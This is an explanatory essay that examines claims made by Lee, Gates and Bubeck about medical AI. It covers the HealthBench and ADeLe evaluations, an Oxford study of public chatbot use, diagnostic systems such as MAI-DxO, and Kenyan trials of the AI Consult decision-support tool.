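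He did not explain what was wrong with the exam's questions, but a typical one supplies the relevant findings and a few possible answers, one of which is correct. The exam can leave many skills untested because a human candidate who does well has also spent years around patients. A model may have the knowledge without those skills. The exam is also a fairly easy test of diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues cite results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which answered 93.3% of questions in the exam's style correctly but only 51.1% of those in a set based on difficult case reports.

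Soon after the three men spoke, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. LLMs generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The model replies to the user's last message in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the reply against a checklist that doctors wrote for that conversation. According to TechRound, the checklists contain 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for harmful content. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

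To see how the scoring works, suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the checklist for the reply is as follows (the criteria and points are invented):

| Criterion | Points available | Points given |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | 10 |
| Asks about recent surgery | 6 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | 4 |
| States a diagnosis with unjustified certainty | −5 | −5 |

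The reply scores 9 out of 20 points, or 0.45. A reply that called for an ambulance and asked about surgery, but was full of jargon, would score 0.8. The score therefore depends on what the doctors thought to include and how much weight they gave it. Flattery doesn't lower the score unless a criterion penalises it or awards points for the missing correction.

In August 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench scores for GPT-5, its earlier models, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which it released that month. HealthBench Hard uses 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus counts only criteria that at least two doctors had validated.

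| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o scores from 0% to 89% depending on the version of HealthBench, so these figures don't measure the share of patients who would get good advice from a model. (A score of zero is possible because penalties can cancel out points.) The ranking is more informative. The open-weight model came within about two points of o3, which supports Bubeck's hope that anyone could soon start from a strong general base. Models released since 2025 very likely score higher. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, supplied the grader and scored its own models, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. The Decoder also reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors, but completeness is one of the five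 qualities graded, and a model can write a long, thorough reply more easily than a doctor.

### Lee's description of ADeLe

In closing remarks he recorded after the conversation, Lee named HealthBench and ADeLe as examples of a new approach. He said they were less about knowledge and multiple-choice exams, and assessed how well models complete everyday tasks in health care or biomedical research. This is a fair description of HealthBench's aim, but it is wrong about ADeLe.

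*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a general method for explaining why models succeed or fail and predicting how they will do on new tasks. GPT-4o rates each question's demands from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and the need to understand other people's minds. The researchers then measure a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions rated no higher on any other scale than on that one. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. Comparing a model's abilities with a new question's demands helps predict whether the model will get it right.

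The method uses 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. Only 967 (6%) come from the two medical sets, one on medical calculations and the other a health section of a multiple-choice test. Others come from law-school and college entrance exams. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, which rules out much of what a doctor says to a patient. Medicine also shares a knowledge scale with law, business and agriculture. ADeLe could still be useful in health care, because researchers can rate new medical tasks on the same scales. They could also add a scale for sycophancy, since Zhou and colleagues designed the system so that others could extend it to traits as well as abilities.

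### Adding real users

Even a realistic benchmark conversation doesn't show what the user does next. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led experiment that tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

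When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

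In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answers. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

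Bean and colleagues' results support Bubeck's complaint about the licensing exam. They gave the models exam-style questions on the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients were not a good substitute for the human participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did badly on different scenarios. This is also a reason for caution about Manoranjan's rates, because all the patients in that study were simulated.

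The participants were not ill, and they used the models between August and October 2024. Today's models are much better and might ask for the missing details more often. Bean and colleagues doubted that better benchmark scores alone would close the gap, and recommended testing models with real users before public release. For Lee's test, that would mean letting doctors consult a model about their own differentials and checking whether they add the missing diagnosis after the model points it out. In the trial by Goh and colleagues that Bubeck cited, doctors with ChatGPT scored well below ChatGPT alone, so a model that corrects a doctor may still not change the doctor's mind.

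## How much should AI do without a doctor?

Lee asked his guests whether AI would replace doctors, or at least some specialists, within about five years. Gates separated delivery (caring for patients) from discovery (finding new treatments or biological knowledge). He thought AI could take over much of the work of organic chemists and people who run laboratory assays before it replaced doctors, because those jobs have testable outputs. He put programming in the same group, according to Microsoft Research's transcript. He thought doctors would last longer because they understand people and keep up long dialogues with them, especially in mental health. He still expected AI to transform the quality and efficiency of health care in that time.

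Gates's two reasons don't always lead to the same conclusion. A dose calculation is part of delivery, but it is easy to check and needs no empathy. A chemist can quickly test whether a reaction made the intended molecule, but finding out whether that molecule helps patients takes years of trials. His argument is therefore more useful for predicting which tasks AI will take over than which professions.

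### Physics and proofs

Bubeck agreed with Gates and said AI was already making discoveries, which he credited to reasoning models. Developers typically train these models on many problems whose answers a computer can check, using reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model still cannot erase what it has written, but it can write that an approach has failed and try another.

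His example was the frustrated Potts model from statistical physics. The version he had in mind describes a chain of sites, each in one of *q* states, often called colours. The chain's energy depends on whether each site matches the next one and whether it matches the one after that. The chain is frustrated when no arrangement of colours can minimise both contributions to the energy at once. Physicists solve such a chain with a transfer matrix, a table with a row and a column for every pair of adjacent colours. The table's largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from its entries, determines how a very long chain behaves. Three colours give a 9×9 table, which is hard to solve exactly.

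Bubeck said that the case of three colours had been open for a long time, and that o3 had reduced it to two. Yin (2025), a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, gives a more modest account in *Exact solution of the frustrated Potts model with next-nearest-neighbor interactions*. He prompted a smaller model, o3-mini-high, step by step. The model made quite a few errors, but the work led to a way of shrinking the 9×9 table to 2×2. Bubeck seems to have confused the size of the table with the number of colours. Chains with three colours behave differently from chains with two.

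The model got no further. Yin then worked out the 2×2 table for any number of colours, which can be written as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ab & \sqrt{a(q-1)} \\ \sqrt{a(q-1)} & b+q-2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here *a* depends on the temperature and the strength of the preference about the nearest neighbour, and *b* on the temperature and the strength of the preference about the site after that. Renaming the colours changes nothing, so we only need to track whether two neighbouring sites match (the first row and column) or differ (the second). As a check, at very high temperatures the preferences stop mattering, *a* and *b* both become 1, and the largest eigenvalue is *q*, as it should be when every site is equally likely to have any of the *q* colours.

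Bubeck was right that a reasoning model had helped to solve an open problem, but he left out how much Yin did. The example still supports Gates's point about checking. A physicist can test such a suggestion and discard it if it fails, so Yin lost little more than some time to the model's errors. A doctor often has to act on a suggested diagnosis before being able to test it.

Lee made the bolder forecast that within five years AI would write mathematical proofs that a computer could easily check but that were too complex for any human mathematician to understand. He mentioned Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can confirm each step. People still have to check that the statement proved is the one they meant, but they don't have to follow the proof to know that it is valid.

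By late 2026, AI had proved major open problems, with proofs checked in Lean. It is harder to judge whether any of these proofs is beyond human understanding. Lean confirms only that a proof is valid, and mathematicians can need years to understand a long one, so a proof that nobody understands yet may still be understood later. Lee's forecast extends to 2030.

He thought the same might happen in cell biology, with experiments showing that something works when nobody can understand why. Doctors have already relied on this kind of evidence with lithium, which they prescribed for bipolar disorder for decades because trials had shown it worked, even though they didn't know how.

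### Supervision and prescriptions

Bubeck gave a different reason from Gates for expecting doctors, lawyers and programmers to remain for a long time. He said that nobody understands how models generalise to situations unlike those they were trained on, and that until this changes, people will not be willing to let a system work without human supervision.

Lee objected that human specialists have the same weakness, since a cardiologist sees a patient differently from a kidney specialist. Bubeck replied that cardiologists know roughly what to expect from each other. If two people have the same training and one copes with an unfamiliar task, the other probably will too, but we have no such basis for predicting what a model will do.

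His argument is about predictability, so it would still apply to a model that made fewer mistakes than doctors on average. A supervisor who cannot tell which cases are risky has to check them all. In the Oxford-led experiment with the public, for example, two very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain got opposite advice.

A long record of good results may be enough, as it was for lithium. Researchers can also run the same model on thousands of cases, which they can't do with a doctor. But that record covers only the kinds of cases tested, and developers often replace their models. Bubeck's argument is therefore strongest for unusual patients and weakest for routine decisions that come up thousands of times in nearly the same form.

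This helps to reconcile it with his answer of "I think yes" when Lee asked whether AI would write prescriptions. He had just predicted that deployment would speed up, because even if progress stopped, existing systems could do far more than anyone was using them for. He thought two more years might be enough for deployment in general if better benchmarks and regulation arrived, but he gave no date for prescribing.

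Utah has since allowed a limited version. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot programme that lets software from Doctronic, a company, renew some prescriptions for long-term conditions. Renewals are among the most routine prescribing decisions, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. A renewal can still go wrong, for instance if the patient has since developed kidney disease, but software can ask about such known risks. Choosing a new drug for a new complaint would be a much harder test of Bubeck's prediction.

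### Microsoft's simulated patients

That harder task starts with a diagnosis, and in October 2026 *Science* published a study of a Microsoft system that diagnoses patients. Most evaluations of diagnostic AI give the model all the facts at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that this system, MAI-DxO, instead chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as the results arrive. It does this by having an LLM simulate a panel of doctors working on the case together.

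The researchers converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated visits. The system or doctor begins with a short summary, and a separate model holds the full case and reveals findings only on request. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results, along with those for a set of more typical emergency cases:

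| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors | 36% with references, 22% without | 47% |

*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, points out that the doctors on the complex cases were general practitioners and general internists. The study did not include the specialists or teams who would handle such patients in real life. A family doctor who scores 36% alone would usually refer the patient to someone else. IT之家 also reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, and that the simulated panel added further gains.

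The emergency result is probably more relevant to ordinary care, and the gap there is still large. But the simulation gives clear answers to every question, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out important details. Every case also has an expected diagnosis, while many people who visit a clinic have nothing seriously wrong. A system that is good at finding rare diseases could send them for needless tests. The study estimated the cost of the tests ordered but could not show whether anyone's health would improve.

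A separate emergency-room study found a smaller advantage for AI. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The two studies used different cases and doctors, so the difference between their results may not mean much. Microsoft plans a better test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. EconoTimes reports no start date.

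### The case for moving faster in Africa

Gates thought the right amount of caution depends on what care a patient would otherwise get. Most people in Africa never meet a doctor, he said, so AI advice is extremely valuable there "because you're comparing it to nothing". Funding cuts had made the shortage worse. He expected poor countries to be more radical than any rich one in building health systems around what he calls "free intelligence".

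The Gates Foundation was already paying for many AI pilots. Some answered patients' questions directly on a narrow subject, such as pregnancy or the symptoms of infectious disease, and others helped health workers. Gates hoped that patients would eventually be able to consult an AI with the broad knowledge of a doctor who understood local conditions, but he said that this did not exist yet.

Sub-Saharan Africa does have a shortage of doctors, with about 0.3 per 1,000 people compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in 2026. But the paper also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. For those patients, the alternative to AI was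 poor care. In Kenya, the alternative is often a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats patients without a doctor present.

Even for someone with no access to care, bad advice can be worse than none. A mother who would have taken her feverish child on a long journey to a clinic might stay at home if a chatbot wrongly reassures her. That risk depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how often people would otherwise have travelled. Gates did not discuss either question.

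Lee suggested that looser regulation might make some uses of AI easier in Africa. There is some support for this in Kenya, where the medical device regulator decided that the tool in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues was outside its remit. But the researchers still needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national science commission.

### The Kenyan studies

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool, AI Consult, into its electronic records. It resembles the AI Bubeck proposed on the podcast, which would run in the background and send notifications sparingly. An earlier version worked only when clinicians asked for feedback, and they used it in about 60% of visits. In the new version, GPT-4o checks the record whenever the clinical officer finishes a section. A green signal means no concerns, yellow means advice that the officer can choose to open, and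 red means a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

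Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with others who did not. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to independent doctors who reviewed the records. The paper estimates that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that without the tool, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of visits in which they triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

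Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The reviewers judged written records, and a tool that prompts for missing details may improve the record more than the care. Penda and OpenAI were also evaluating their own product.

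Agweyu and colleagues therefore ran a more independent trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation, at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel of Kenyan family doctors again preferred the records of officers with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both diagnosis and treatment plan. Yet the tool had no clear effect on several things the researchers measured directly, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the LLM's cost of 4 cents.

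The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with it (odds ratio 0.77).

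Agweyu and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The likeliest cause is that the two groups saw patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the tool happened to be in heavy use, the tool would look bad in the totals even if it helped everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

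| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Total | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The adjusted analysis is the better guide because it accounts for the clinic and the individual officer. Its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this count is weaker evidence than it seems.

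Even the adjusted result may be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large benefit to a small harm. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

The officers' responses to red alerts may partly explain why any benefit was small. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified 72% of the time. The reviewers had not met the patients, and an officer may have known something that wasn't in the record. Still, human supervision seems to have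 blocked a lot of good advice, a drawback that Bubeck's argument leaves out.

Both studies tested advice to a trained clinician who made the decisions, so neither shows what happens without one. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI may matter most for access to care, which the trial did not examine. To test Gates's claim, researchers would have to give an AI system to people with no clinic within reach and compare their health with that of similar people who don't have the system. The closest evidence so far is the Oxford-led experiment, in which chatbots did not help people in Britain choose the right action. But those participants had access to search engines and good health websites, and the models dated from 2024.

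Gates's foundation announced Horizon1000 with OpenAI in January 2026 without waiting for such a test. The project aims to bring AI to 1,000 primary-care clinics in Africa by 2028. The foundation then pledged $1 billion in September.

### Predictions for 2027 and beyond

Gates predicted "massive pilots" within two years, with millions of patient visits in general medicine and mental health. He expected AI to still assist clinicians in these pilots, but thought the resulting data and confidence would justify giving it more autonomy, such as letting it talk at night to someone panicking about their mental health and call for help if necessary. The two-year period for his and Bubeck's predictions ends around the middle of 2027.

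The number of visits looks achievable. Penda alone sees over 1,000 patients a day, or nearly 400,000 a year, and thousands of American health facilities use AI scribes. Whether those visits will justify more autonomy is less certain. The Kenyan trial followed nearly 10,000 patients carefully and could not establish whether the tool helped them. Millions of visits without a comparison group would be even weaker evidence of whether AI helps patients.

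Gates had also told politicians in countries with national health systems that AI could improve care and ease doctors' workloads so much that voters would re-elect them for it. He gave no date for these improvements.

Lee made the longest-range prediction, in remarks he recorded after the conversation. He expected doctors to be able to ask an AI how other people with similar data were diagnosed and treated, and how they fared, an approach known as "patients like me." He thought it would become real "within our lifetimes" and saw no remaining barriers.

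Doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a simple search of medical records could make a good treatment look harmful. The totals in the Kenyan trial similarly made AI Consult look slightly worse than not using it. Researchers there could adjust for the clinic because they knew where each patient had been treated. An AI searching ordinary records would have to adjust for how ill each patient was, and doctors often don't write down their reasons for choosing a treatment.
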